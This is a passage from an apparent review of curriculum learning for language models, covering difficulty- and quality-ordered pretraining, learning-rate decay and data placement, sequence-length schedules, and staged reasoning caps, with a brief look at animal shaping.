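This method is also hard to use for saving on annotation, because computing a success rate requires the correct answers, which are often what the budget is meant to pay for. Without them, one would need another estimate of difficulty, such as how often the model gives different answers to the same question.

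Later work supports extra training on hard problems, within limits. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained language models by testing many randomly altered copies and moving the model's weights towards those of the more successful copies. Problems that few copies solved counted more and came up more often. The method stopped replaying a problem once the model had mastered it, or once no copy had solved it in several consecutive evaluations. Average accuracy across five models rose from 72.07% to 73.53% on GSM8K, and from 48.34% to 49.20% on five harder benchmarks. These small gains come from reweighting and replay together.

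### When the two kinds of advice are compatible

Weinshall and colleagues' theorems showed that some of the conflict between favouring easy examples and favouring hard ones disappears once it is clear which model defines difficulty. RHO-LOSS applies nearly the same idea by favouring examples that are hard for the current model but easy for a second model trained on held-out data. The second model stands in for the best possible model.

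When easy-first and hard-first methods measure difficulty the same way, the choice between them depends on how reliable the labels are, how much data there is and what the model can already do. Hard examples are a good use of computation when the labels are reliable, there is plenty of data, and the model sometimes succeeds on them. Easy examples are safer when many labels are wrong or data is scarce. They are also necessary when the model never succeeds on the hard ones and rewards are its only source of feedback. Wang and colleagues similarly divide the uses of curricula into guiding a model towards a difficult task and reducing the effect of noisy data.

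These conditions can change during training, so both kinds of advice can apply to the same run. Training can start with easy examples and spend less time on them once the model has learned them. Zhang and colleagues used a similar schedule that periodically removed the easiest groups. Putting those groups back lets the model relearn anything it has forgotten.

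## Ordering pretraining text by difficulty and saving the best data for the end

A language model gets most of its training in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Developers usually make a single pass over this text, so sorting a fixed collection changes when the model sees each document but not how often. The growing pools used with images change both.

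Some researchers sort pretraining text by difficulty, from simple to complex wording, while others sort it by quality, from ordinary web pages to text that resembles textbooks or careful explanations. Sorting by quality is not an easy-to-hard curriculum and may even run from hard to easy. Low-quality text tends to be noisy, and noisy text is hard by the measure Weinshall and colleagues used, the loss under the best possible model.

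### Sorting by difficulty

Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, trained more than 200 language models on English web text. Their main experiments trained models with 0.5 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, and their longest run used 100 billion tokens. They scored each text on six measures: compressibility, vocabulary diversity, Flesch readability, length in tokens, tokens per word, and perplexity (how improbable the text is) under a simple language model.

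They tried three ways of using the scores. Strict ordering sorted all the text from easy to hard. Paced sampling divided the text into ten difficulty groups, went through the groups in order, and shuffled the text within each one. Interleaving made ten passes from easy to hard, each on a different billion tokens. Some paced runs also changed the amount of easy text. In one, the easiest group supplied 26% of the training tokens and the hardest 0.3%.

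The table shows some of the better results, measured by average accuracy on eight benchmarks. The last column gives the reduction in training steps needed to match the best score achieved with random ordering.

| Method | Difficulty score | Gain in accuracy | Fewer steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ordering | Varied vocabulary | 1.8% | 17.9% |
| Strict ordering | Number of tokens | about 0 | 27.5% |
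| Paced, more hard text | Number of tokens | 1.1% | 29.8% |
| Interleaved | Compression | 2.2% | 41.7% |

Most of the benefit came early or midway through training. With five of the six difficulty scores, strict ordering beat random order for roughly the first 4 billion tokens, and then the gap narrowed. Sorting by perplexity helped at first, but accuracy fell later, probably because the most improbable texts were often junk. Interleaving helped with only two of the six scores.

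The largest gains came from using a curriculum as a warm-up. A model trained on 10 billion tokens sorted by vocabulary, then another 10 billion in random order, finished up to 3.5% ahead of one trained in random order throughout. The lead was 2.0% for a model with 3 billion parameters, and 3.1 points when training of the smaller model continued to 100 billion tokens.

A curriculum run might peak early only because the model has not yet reached the worst text. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took three curriculum runs that peaked early, kept only the text used before the peak, shuffled it and trained new models on it. These models beat those trained on the full data in random order but did worse than the original curriculum runs. So part of the benefit came from leaving out the hardest text and part from the order of the rest.

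The size of these gains is hard to judge from the benchmarks. A model from the same set-up scored 18% on OpenBookQA and 19% on ARC-Challenge, where guessing among four answers gives about 25%. It scored 49% on WinoGrande, where guessing between two answers gives 50%. Changes in the average therefore depend mostly on the few tests where a model this small can beat guessing. However, Zhang and colleagues ran six of their best settings three times, and the curriculum results overlapped very little with the baseline.

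### The same phases in a different order

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, used much longer training runs of 300 billion tokens. They trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on the Pile, a mix of web pages, code, books and papers. They compared random order with sorting the text by word frequency, by verb variety, and by age of acquisition, the age at which people typically learn a word. For models with a billion parameters, they compared only random order and sorting by verb variety.

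Their orders don't always match what a person would call easy to hard. Sorting by frequency put rare words first, the opposite of the vocabulary curriculum of Bengio and colleagues. The texts with rare words included a lot of code and structured data, which a language model can predict fairly well. Texts with low scores on all three measures also tended to have lower loss, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.76.

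To compare how the models developed, Elgaar and Amiri took 14 measurements of the weights at each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). They fitted a hidden Markov model, which divides a sequence of measurements into a small number of recurring states. Models trained with different data orders went through the same states but spent different amounts of time in each. This comparison covered only the models with 14 million parameters, and using the same five states for every data order could hide smaller differences.

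Order did affect stability in the smaller models. Under random order, models with up to 70 million parameters had noisier gradients. In models with up to 160 million parameters, a few directions dominated the output layer late in training, and the loss rose again after its initial fall. Sorting the text largely prevented this. The difference nearly disappeared at 410 million parameters.

In a small-model test that ordered text by verb variety, reversing the order removed the late gain in accuracy, but the output layer remained more stable than under random order. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one type of question grammar by about 9 points on average, with no benefit at 410 million parameters. Sorting by frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points.

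These effects may not come from difficulty. Sorting by frequency put more GitHub code at the start and more general web pages at the end, so the subject matter changed along with the vocabulary. The results also fit poorly with those of Zhang and colleagues, who still saw a benefit in larger models. The two teams used different scores, data and measures of success, so it is unclear which of these caused the disagreement.

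Curricula have also done poorly on much smaller amounts of text. In the 2023 BabyLM challenge, teams trained language models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear. Many tried child-like curricula that moved from simple to complex language. The organizers reported that these attempts were mostly unsuccessful, though a few brought modest gains.

### The annealing phase

A simple form of ordering by quality is now common. Developers train on broad web text for most of the run, then switch to a mixture with more carefully selected text, such as books, mathematics and code. The learning rate usually falls during this last phase, which is called annealing or mid-training.

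Many developers use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, or WSD. The learning rate rises quickly to its peak, stays there for most of the run, and then falls. One common formula for the last part is

η = η₀(1 − √r) + η_T√r,

where η₀ is the peak rate, η_T is the final rate and r is the fraction of the decay phase completed. If the final rate is close to zero, the rate falls to half its peak after a quarter of the decay phase and averages about a third of its peak over the whole phase.

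Lowering the learning rate reduces the noise in training. Each update depends on a small batch of text, so it moves the weights partly in a useful direction and partly at random. Large updates make fast progress, but the weights settle only when updates become small. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found in *Straight to Zero* that lowering the learning rate linearly to zero consistently beat other schedules when the amount of data suited the model's size. A model trained this way on 80 tokens per parameter reached a lower loss than one trained on 200 tokens per parameter with the rate falling only to a tenth of its peak. Keeping the learning rate high to learn more from good data therefore gives up some of this improvement.

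*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recipe. The Chinese video company Bilibili trained a model with 1.9 billion parameters on 2.8 trillion tokens. During the last 400 billion tokens, the decay phase, the learning rate fell to 1% of its peak. Books, encyclopedias, academic papers and science texts made up about 10% of the training data overall, and Li and colleagues raised their share substantially in the decay phase.

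They also trained two versions of the model to measure the effect of instruction data, which consists of questions or requests with answers. One version trained on some of this data in the decay phase, and the other never did. The first averaged 64.92 on six benchmarks and the second 50.61. On GSM8K, the set of school word problems, the scores were 28.2% and 12.6%. Instruction data resembles the tests in format, so practice with that format can account for much of a large gain during annealing. The comparison also doesn't test timing, because neither version trained on the same instruction data earlier.

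A rise in scores during the annealing phase is weak evidence on its own that saving the best data for the end helped. Li and colleagues saw an unexplained surge in benchmark scores in the middle of the stable phase, when the learning rate was constant. Measuring the effect of late placement requires a second run with the same data in another order.

### Why decay weakens the best data

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, made such comparisons and identified a conflict between the two parts of the annealing recipe. The usual update is

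θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜgₜ,

where θ stands for the model's weights, g for the gradient on the current batch and η for the learning rate. Lowering η shrinks the noise in the gradient, but it shrinks the useful part by the same factor. The learning rate thus acts as a weight on each example. In their standard runs it fell from 0.003 to 0.00001, so a gradient at the very end moved the model only 1/300 as far as the same gradient would have at the peak. Modern optimizers also rescale the gradient, but the learning rate still largely determines the size of the update.

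In the main experiments, Luo and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of filtered web text. A simple classifier had scored each document by its similarity to sources considered good, such as instruction data and top posts from a forum for plain-language explanations. They sorted the documents by these scores without removing any.

With a constant learning rate, ordering the data from lowest to highest quality gave a much lower validation loss than random order. Most of this advantage disappeared with a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule. It also shrank with a cosine schedule, in which the rate falls gradually over nearly the whole run. The advantage got smaller as the decay phase grew from 0% to 37% of training. Lowering the final learning rate also reduced it, eventually to a negligible level.

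The validation loss somewhat favours ascending order because its test set contained the documents that the same classifier scored highest, which closely resemble the last documents in an ascending run. The benchmark results are a fairer test and show a smaller gain.

Zhang and colleagues report using a fixed learning rate in their difficulty experiments, so learning-rate decay did not reduce the benefit of their curricula. But their random-order baseline also went without the benefit it gets from decay, so their gains might be smaller against a baseline with a well-tuned schedule.

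### Slower decay and averaged checkpoints

One remedy is to lower the learning rate less. With random order, Luo and colleagues got the best results with a final rate close to zero. With ascending order, the best final rate was about 0.001, a third of the peak, and the tuned curriculum then beat the best random-order run.

The other remedy is to keep the learning rate constant and average the weights of the last few checkpoints. If a weight is 10, 13 and 15 at three successive checkpoints, its average is 12.67, which equals 10 plus two-thirds of the first change and one-third of the second. Averaging therefore also reduces the influence of the latest updates, but far less than a near-zero learning rate does. It also cancels some of the random movement between checkpoints.

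The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks. In the two-stage runs, the model trained on 29 billion tokens of less filtered web text and 5 billion tokens of better text. The random runs kept the better text for the second stage and shuffled each stage separately, while the ascending runs sorted all the text together. The averaged runs combined six checkpoints, generally giving more weight to recent ones.

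| Learning rate | Order | Filtered text | Two-stage data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSD, close to zero at the end | Random | 50.56 | 47.49 |
| WSD, close to zero at the end | Ascending quality | 50.34 | 48.01 |
| Constant, with averaging | Random | 49.94 | 47.71 |
| Constant, with averaging | Ascending quality | 50.95 | 48.69 |

On the filtered text, sorting lowered accuracy by 0.22 points with WSD but raised it by 1.01 points with averaging. Sorting with averaging beat the strongest ordinary recipe, random order with WSD, by only 0.39 points. The two-stage approach beat the same baseline by 1.20 points. Combining ascending order, moderate decay and averaging gave the largest improvement, with an average score 1.64% higher than random order with standard decay.

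These gains are small compared with the variation on individual tests. Scores on ARC-Challenge, one of the eight benchmarks, ranged from 36.1 to 42.1 across the runs on filtered text, although the overall averages differed by less than two points. The best recipe also varied. On the less filtered text alone, a constant learning rate with averaging beat moderate decay with averaging, 47.06 to 46.42. When Luo and colleagues used a different quality score on the filtered text, moderate decay was better.

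Sorting only the second stage of the two-stage run gave an accuracy of 47.45, slightly below the standard baseline, while sorting each stage separately gave 48.69. This doesn't fit the simplest version of Luo and colleagues' explanation. If the benefit came only from training on the very best text at a high learning rate, sorting the second stage alone should have helped. They suggest that sorting the first stage lets the model forget some of the worst text before it finishes training.

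They also analyzed a toy problem with M examples, where better examples lie closer to the right answer. With random order, the error doesn't shrink as M grows. It doesn't shrink with ascending order either if the learning rate decays over the last 10% of training. But if ascending order is combined with a shorter decay or averaging, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to M^(−2/3), so a thousand times as many examples cut it by a factor of about 100. The toy problem assumes that low-quality examples pull the model towards a wrong answer. If they were only noisier, random order would not be at such a disadvantage.

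### Predicting where good data should go

If the learning rate has to fall, another solution is to move the good data. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) developed a way to find the best position for it. They train a model on text in random order, then use the finished model to recompute the loss on every training batch. Plotting this loss against when each batch was used in training gives a training re-evaluation curve. A low point on the curve marks text that the final model still predicts well.

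An experiment tested whether the curve's low points are also good places for valuable data. Each model had 610 million parameters and trained on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of code-rich text. The experiment used ten models for each of three learning-rate schedules, and each of the ten saw the code-rich text in a different tenth of the run. For all three schedules, the position that gave the best results on code-rich validation text matched the low point of the curve, and it beat mixing the text evenly throughout the run.

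In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The best place for the code-rich text was just before the drop. The ordinary training loss kept falling after the drop, so a developer relying only on that loss would have chosen a worse position.

The curve would be of little use if it required a full training run first, but its shape is predictable. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, includes weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and so gradually erases old updates. If λ is the strength of the weight decay, the update at step i contributes to the final weights in proportion to

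cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ).

The first factor is large when the learning rate is high. The remaining factors account for the later shrinking.

Suppose training lasts 50,000 steps with λ = 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.001 until step 35,000 and 0.00001 after that. An update just before the drop counts about 98 times as much as the last update, because its learning rate is 100 times as high and it shrinks only slightly afterward. The first update counts only 3% as much as one just before the drop. The most influential text therefore comes just before the drop, about 70% of the way through training.

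These contributions don't fully determine the curve. An early update may help less than its size suggests, because the rest of the network has changed since then. Bergsma and colleagues therefore adjust for the fraction of training completed, t, by predicting the shape of the curve as 1 − √c × t^m, where c is rescaled. They used models with 111 million parameters to estimate how m depends on the training settings. The predicted and actual shapes had a correlation of about 0.98 for models with up to 3.3 billion parameters.

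The predictions also fit some published recipes. OLMo 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used its high-quality mixture for the last 5.7% of training, which matches a narrow dip in the predicted curve. Another team got its best results by using better data for the last 40%, and the predicted curve for its recipe had a much wider dip.

The method may explain a result in Meta's report on Llama 3, where adding the GSM8K training problems to the annealing phase greatly helped the 8-billion-parameter model but not the 405-billion-parameter one. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's annealing phase covered only 40 million tokens, or about three updates, at a learning rate close to zero. However, the larger model may also have had less to learn from school word problems.

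They tested the method at a larger scale by further training a 3.9-billion-parameter model that had already seen 900 billion tokens. They added 1.3 billion tokens of math-rich text to an extra 18 billion tokens. Putting the math-rich text in the middle, at the low point of the curve, worked better than putting it at the end for all three learning rates. The differences were small, and with the highest learning rate, neither position matched the original model.

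### Choosing the data and the learning rate together

A developer can therefore either move the good data earlier or delay the fall in the learning rate. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) compares these options in more than 250 runs. The main model had 630 million parameters and had trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. It then trained on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or about 48% were mathematical text. Each comparison varied when the mathematical text appeared but kept its total amount fixed.

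When the learning rate fell throughout this second stage, introducing the mathematical text early and mixing it with web text worked better, but with a constant rate it was better to save all the mathematical text for a final stretch without web text. Both results held at all three amounts, and for another type of model that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

Suppose that 10% of the tokens are mathematical and the learning rate falls linearly to zero. If all the mathematical tokens come in the last tenth of training, the average learning rate while the model sees them is 5% of the starting rate. If they make up half the text in the last fifth, the average is 10%. Mixing them with web text therefore doubles their weight in the updates, but it also leaves more time for later web text to overwrite what the model learned. With a constant learning rate, mixing has the same disadvantage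 without adding any weight.

Changing the learning rate worked better than moving the data alone. The lowest loss came from keeping the rate high after the mathematical text was added and lowering it only near the end. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the decay length, the best decay lasted between 10% and 40% of the period containing the mathematical text. This is compatible with Luo and colleagues' results, because both recipes train on most of the good data at a high rate and still reduce the noise at the end. Success was measured by loss on text like the added data, so the size of any benefit on other tasks is less clear.

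Another way to use good data fully is to train on it in smaller batches. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, analyzed a linear regression model in which low-quality data has noisier labels. The noise in an update is proportional to the variance of the labels divided by the batch size. If good data has a quarter of the variance, batches a quarter as large give the same noise and four times as many updates from the same data.

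In this simple model, saving the good data for the end works better when the batch size is constant. But when noise is the main obstacle and the batch size follows its best schedule, the good data helps equally wherever it is placed.

Zhu and colleagues used this in a recipe that lowers the batch size when the good data begins and raises it again near the end. When they mid-trained a 15-billion-parameter model on 108 billion tokens, average accuracy was 1.70 points higher with the recipe than with WSD. They compared it with other training schedules, not other data orders, so the gain is not evidence that saving good data for the end works better than mixing it in throughout.

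In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of quality ordering with averaged checkpoints. They trained a model with about 2 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, at a computing cost of about $6,900. The first 439 billion tokens were the same for every version. For the remaining 960 billion, they compared three setups: random order with a falling learning rate, ascending quality with a falling learning rate, and ascending quality with a final stretch at a constant rate and six checkpoints averaged together.

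They sorted the text within each source and then combined pieces of the same rank, so quality rose during training while the mix of sources stayed roughly the same. A change of subject matter is therefore less likely to explain their result than it is in Elgaar and Amiri's experiments.

They estimated how much training compute random order would need to reach the same average score on 15 benchmarks. The estimate was 1.65 times the compute actually used for ascending quality with a falling learning rate, and 2.40 times for the version with averaging. Ordering by quality therefore still helped under decay, unlike in the earlier result on filtered text. These multiples depend on a curve fitted to runs with random order, and where accuracy rises slowly with compute, a small gain in accuracy can look like a large saving in compute. The study shares its first author and corresponding authors with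 the 2025 experiments, so it is not an independent confirmation.

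## Growing the length of sequences and of reasoning

Zhang and colleagues used the number of tokens in a document as one of their difficulty scores for pretraining. A developer can also control length directly, by cutting the same text into short pieces early in training and longer ones later. In reinforcement learning, a developer can limit the length of answers or the number of steps a problem takes, and raise the limit over time. These schedules may reduce the compute needed for training, make training more stable, or help a model handle lengths it never trained on, though the evidence for the last benefit is much weaker.

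### What short sequences save

A transformer's attention mechanism compares each token with all the earlier tokens in its sequence, which takes about L²/2 comparisons for a sequence of L tokens. Doubling the length therefore quadruples the attention computation per sequence, but only doubles it per token, since each sequence holds twice as many tokens. The rest of the network uses the same amount of computation per token at any length.

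Suppose a run spends the first half of its tokens on sequences of 2,048 tokens and the second half on sequences of 8,192. Attention takes a quarter as much compute per token in the first half, so the run uses 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625 of the attention compute of a run at full length. That saves 37.5% of the attention compute but much less of the whole run. In *Dataset Decomposition*, Pouransari and colleagues (2024) timed a model with a billion parameters at 243 milliseconds per training step for the shorter length and 304 for the longer one, with equal numbers of tokens. The average is 273.5 milliseconds, 10% less than at the longer length. Longer sequences would save more, because attention would make up a larger share of the compute.

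### Starting short

Press, Smith and Lewis (2020), in *Shortformer*, trained a language model on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia for 205 epochs. The baseline, which used sequences of 3,072 tokens throughout, reached a perplexity of 18.65. Using 128-token sequences for the first 50 epochs before switching to 3,072 lowered the perplexity to 17.52 and took 87% of the baseline's training time. Some schedules matched the baseline's perplexity in 37% of its training time. But a run that didn't switch until epoch 200 ended at 23.80, so the short stage can last too long. The gain in perplexity came from training on heavily repeated data, so it may not carry over to single-pass pretraining.

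Li, Zhang and He (2021), in *The Stability-Efficiency Dilemma*, were more interested in stability. Large batches and high learning rates make better use of many GPUs, but they can cause sudden jumps in the loss. Their remedy, sequence-length warmup, sets the length at step t to

L(t) = L₀ + (L₁ − L₀) × min(t/T, 1),

where L₀ is the starting length, L₁ is the full length and T is the number of steps the growth takes. For a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the length grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens over 45,000 steps, so it was 544 halfway through.

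They counted the steps on which the loss was more than 1.2 times its previous minimum. With large batches at full length, this happened on 3.68% of steps, and the worst loss was 5.65 times the minimum. With length warmup it never happened. Increasing the batch size gradually also reduces the amount of text in early steps, but still left 2.01% of steps above the threshold. So sequence length mattered, not just the amount of text per step. The length also had to increase gradually. With a two-stage schedule like that of Press and colleagues, the loss spiked when the length jumped from 128 to 1,024.

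Sequence-length warmup matched the small-batch baseline's test results in 121 hours instead of 341. Most of this saving came from larger batches, which warmup made stable enough to use. With small batches, warmup cut the time only to 286 hours.

The reason for the added stability is less certain. Loss spikes tended to coincide with extreme values in Adam's running average of squared gradients, but the correlation was only about 0.25. Li, Zhang and He say the correlation doesn't establish a cause. They also warn that shorter sequences aren't necessarily easier.

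### Grouping text by length

Developers often join documents end to end and cut the result into equal pieces, so one piece can contain text from several unrelated documents. Pouransari and colleagues instead split each document into pieces whose lengths are powers of two and group the pieces into buckets by length. A document of 1,300 tokens becomes pieces of 1,024, 256, 16 and 4 tokens. Each training step takes enough pieces from a single bucket to keep the number of tokens per step constant.

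The table compares billion-parameter models after training on 103 billion tokens. The bucketed runs used equal amounts of text from six buckets, with sequence lengths from 256 to 8,192 tokens, and differed only in order. In the "gradual" runs, each bucket was twice as likely to be sampled as the next longer one until it ran out. In the "steep" runs, it was 100 times as likely, which is close to strictly sorting by length.

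| Training data and order | 14 ordinary benchmarks | Questions over many documents |
|---|---|---|
| Joined documents, always 8,192 tokens | 51.5 | 24.4 |
| Buckets in random order | 53.8 | 23.0 |
| Short to long, gradual, one pass | 54.0 | 25.9 |
| Short to long, gradual, eight cycles | 54.4 | 28.0 |
| Short to long, steep, one pass | 54.1 | 27.0 |
| Short to long, steep, eight cycles | 54.9 | 24.1 |
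| Long to short, steep, one pass | 50.3 | 19.6 |

On the ordinary benchmarks, most of the gain came from the buckets, which added 2.3 points in random order. The best curriculum added another 1.1. On questions over many documents, buckets alone didn't help, so the gain came from the curriculum. Repeating the cycle keeps the long sequences from all arriving when the learning rate is low. A low learning rate also weakens the effect of good data saved for the end of pretraining.

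Pouransari and colleagues also report reaching a target accuracy up to six times faster than the baseline. The target was the baseline's best score, and the baseline had almost stopped improving by the time it got there. On a second data set, with equal numbers of tokens, the method cut training time by 14% to 24%.

None of this made the models good at handling sequences longer than those they were trained on. A model trained only on 1,024-token sequences scored 0.2% on questions about documents totaling roughly 2,000 tokens, while one trained on the natural mix of lengths scored 26.7%.

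### Extending the context late in training

Developers now commonly do most of their pretraining on sequences of moderate length and switch to longer ones near the end. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two models that handle images as well as text, describes 120,000 steps with sequences of 8,192 tokens, followed by 10,000 steps with sequences of 32,768. The batch size stayed at 1,536 sequences, so the long stage was 8% of the steps but about a quarter of the tokens. If every sequence was full, the schedule used about 44% of the attention computation needed to train on the same number of tokens at the longer length throughout. The second stage also introduced video.

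A more gradual schedule may also improve the model. *SkyLadder* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that models pretrained on shorter sequences consistently beat those pretrained on longer ones when both saw the same number of tokens. The team then trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, increasing the sequence length during training. Scores on common benchmarks rose by up to 3.7%, and training was up to 22% faster.

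Reinforcement learning on long documents similarly increases input length in stages. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes raising the input limit from 16,000 to 24,000 tokens for a model that works on several code files at once, because starting with long inputs made performance worse. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) uses stages of 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

### Longer programs

Length can also refer to the task. Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained a recurrent network to read short Python programs one character at a time and predict the number each program prints. They controlled difficulty through the number of digits in the program's numbers and the number of nested operations. They compared four schedules:

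- The baseline trained only on programs of the target difficulty.
- The naive curriculum started with one-digit numbers and a single operation. It added a digit whenever progress stopped, and after reaching the target number of digits it added an operation and went back to one digit.
- The mixed schedule chose both settings at random for every program, up to the target.
- The combined schedule drew some examples from the naive curriculum and some from the mix.

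The naive curriculum sometimes did worse than the baseline. The combined schedule did best in every test on programs, and it reached 99% accuracy at adding two nine-digit numbers. It did not always beat the mixed schedule at memorizing a string of digits.

The mixed schedule is the closest to random order, so comparing it with the combined schedule is the best test of whether the order helped. The combined schedule did better on programs, but not consistently on memorization.

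Zaremba and Sutskever's explanation, which they did not test directly, is that a network trained only on short examples learns to use all its memory on them. To add two five-digit numbers, it has to store at least five digits, and nothing in training leads it to keep any memory free. When six-digit numbers arrive, it has to compress what it stores to make room, which may be hard to learn. Including a few longer examples from the start would make it less likely to use all its memory on short ones.

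The accuracy figures also overstate the network's performance, because it was given the correct earlier digits when predicting each new one. If errors were independent, 99% accuracy per character would mean that about 90% of ten-character answers were entirely correct.

The programs also show that length is only a proxy for difficulty. All four networks got 5997 − 738 wrong but correctly evaluated an expression more than three times as long, which contained two conditions and a multiplication. One of the conditions was false, so the program skipped the multiplication and printed a number that already appeared in its text, which the networks only had to find and copy.

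### Raising the cap on reasoning

In RLVR, the developer sets a maximum number of tokens for each response. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that a response that reaches this cap before giving an answer normally gets no reward, even if its reasoning was sound. A low cap reduces the compute needed for training because the model spends less time writing each response, but it also penalizes responses to problems that need long solutions.

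In *DeepScaleR*, Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) raised the cap in stages. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by training on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and trained it further on about 40,000 math problems. The table shows the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition, averaged over 16 attempts per question.

| Cap | Training steps | GPUs | Accuracy at the end |
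|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 0 to 1,040 | 8 | 33% |
| 16,000 tokens | 1,040 to 1,520 | 32 | 38% |
| 24,000 tokens | from 1,520 | 32 | 43% |

Agentica's *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview* model card gives both 38% and 43% for the end of the second stage. The card for a later model, *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, gives 38%.

The model's final accuracy was 14.3 points higher than the 28.8% that the original model scored in the standard evaluation. The rise is about 20 points if measured from the model's starting score of 22.9% with the 8,000-token cap, but about six of those points only made up for the effect of the cap. The number of attempts per training problem also doubled after the first stage, so the cap was not the only thing that changed.

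Training took 3,800 GPU hours and cost about $4,500. Luo, Tan and colleagues compare this with an estimated 70,000 GPU hours to repeat DeepSeek-R1's training at the same model size. That estimate assumes about 8,000 steps and a cap of at least 32,000 tokens, whereas their run lasted about 1,700 steps and started from a model that could already reason. Their lower token cap therefore explains only part of the 18-fold difference in GPU hours.

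*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares a training run that capped responses at 16,000 tokens throughout with one that started at 8,000 and raised the cap later. The second run caught up with the first within about 500 steps of the increase. In tests with a limit of 32,000 tokens, training at the low cap had cut the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 with similar accuracy. The low initial cap therefore saved computation but did not improve accuracy.

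Others have since adopted the approach. An unsigned model card, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview Reproduce*, reports that a repeat of the original recipe scored 56.4 on average, compared with 57.0 for the original. But in one set of experiments in *FastCuRL* (2025), keeping the cap at 16,000 worked better than raising or lowering it.

The most serious objection comes from programming tasks. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, found that a low initial cap made responses shorter and less varied, and that raising the cap later did not fully reverse this. The effect was stronger with a lower cap or a longer first stage, and after a certain point the models barely recovered. The paper shows this in plots without giving exact figures.

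The two results may differ because the Skywork and DeepScaleR models already wrote very long answers before training and the programming models didn't. A cap could therefore remove unnecessary text from the Skywork and DeepScaleR models' answers. One of the programming models scored 34.1% with a 4,000-token limit and 34.7% with 8,000 before training, so few of its correct answers needed more than 4,000 tokens. Its responses would normally have grown longer during training, and an early cap may have stopped it from learning to use more tokens.

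Some models do benefit from a higher token limit at test time than they had in training. The method of Li, Huang and colleagues sometimes ignores cut-off responses instead of treating them as failures. The same programming model, trained with this method at a limit of 4,000 tokens, scored 37.7% at that limit and 38.7% at 8,000. This small gain doesn't show that the model can solve problems with more steps than those in training.

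### Chaining short problems together

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by linking school word problems from GSM8K into chains. For example, the first problem might ask how many eggs are in four boxes of six, and the next might ask how many cakes a baker can make with that many eggs if each cake takes three. The model sees the whole chain at once and gets a reward only if the final answer is right.

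The original model, with 3 billion parameters, solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would solve 68.6% of chains of two problems and 56.8% of chains of three. It actually solved 35.1% and 20.1%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains require separate skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

Their curriculum had 200 training steps on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. The table shows accuracy on the two longest chain lengths.

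| Chain length | Original model | After training on shorter chains only | After training on this length too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 problems | 6.7% | 15.6% | 18.8% |
| 5 problems | 3.6% | 9.2% | 9.8% |

Most of the improvement came before the model had trained on chains of that length. The improvement makes the next stage more productive, because the model makes eight attempts at each problem and learns nothing when all eight fail. That happens about 75% of the time when each attempt has a 3.6% chance of success, and about 46% of the time when the chance is 9.2%.

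Training only on single problems or only on chains of five brought no improvement on long chains. Neither did a random mix of all five lengths, even with the same amount of computation. The mix's failure is surprising, because it included short chains that the model could often solve, and mixing had worked well for Zaremba and Sutskever. But their network was given the correct answer to every training example, while this one learned only from rewards.

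The success on longer chains is consistent with the near-zero scores on long documents in Pouransari and colleagues' experiments. Those documents were longer than any sequence the models had trained on, while a chain of five word problems has more steps than the chains used in training but fits easily within the sequence lengths used to pretrain modern models.

Motwani and colleagues also report gains on competition mathematics, with up to 2.06 times the original model's accuracy across the harder tests. But every problem in the chains is still a school word problem, so a longer chain mainly tests whether the model can carry results forward, not whether it can solve a harder problem.

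## What human teaching and animal training suggest about difficulty

Motwani and colleagues' model earned a reward only when it solved a whole chain of problems, and it improved on long chains only after practising on shorter ones. Animal trainers have long had a similar problem. A pigeon that is fed only for pecking a disc can't learn from that reward if it never happens to peck the disc. B. F. Skinner's solution, called shaping, was to reward rough approximations first. The trainer might feed the pigeon for turning towards the disc, later only for approaching it, and finally only for pecking it.

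A related technique, fading, changes the examples instead of the reward. The trainer starts with an exaggerated version of the difference the learner has to detect and gradually makes it subtler. Saglietti and colleagues trace experiments of this kind back to 1927, when dogs learned a visual discrimination with or without a curriculum. Later studies found benefits in mice, rats, pigeons and people, and for sounds and touch as well as images. Animal training often fails entirely without stages of increasing difficulty, and the International Brain Laboratory uses six of them to train mice on its standard decision task.

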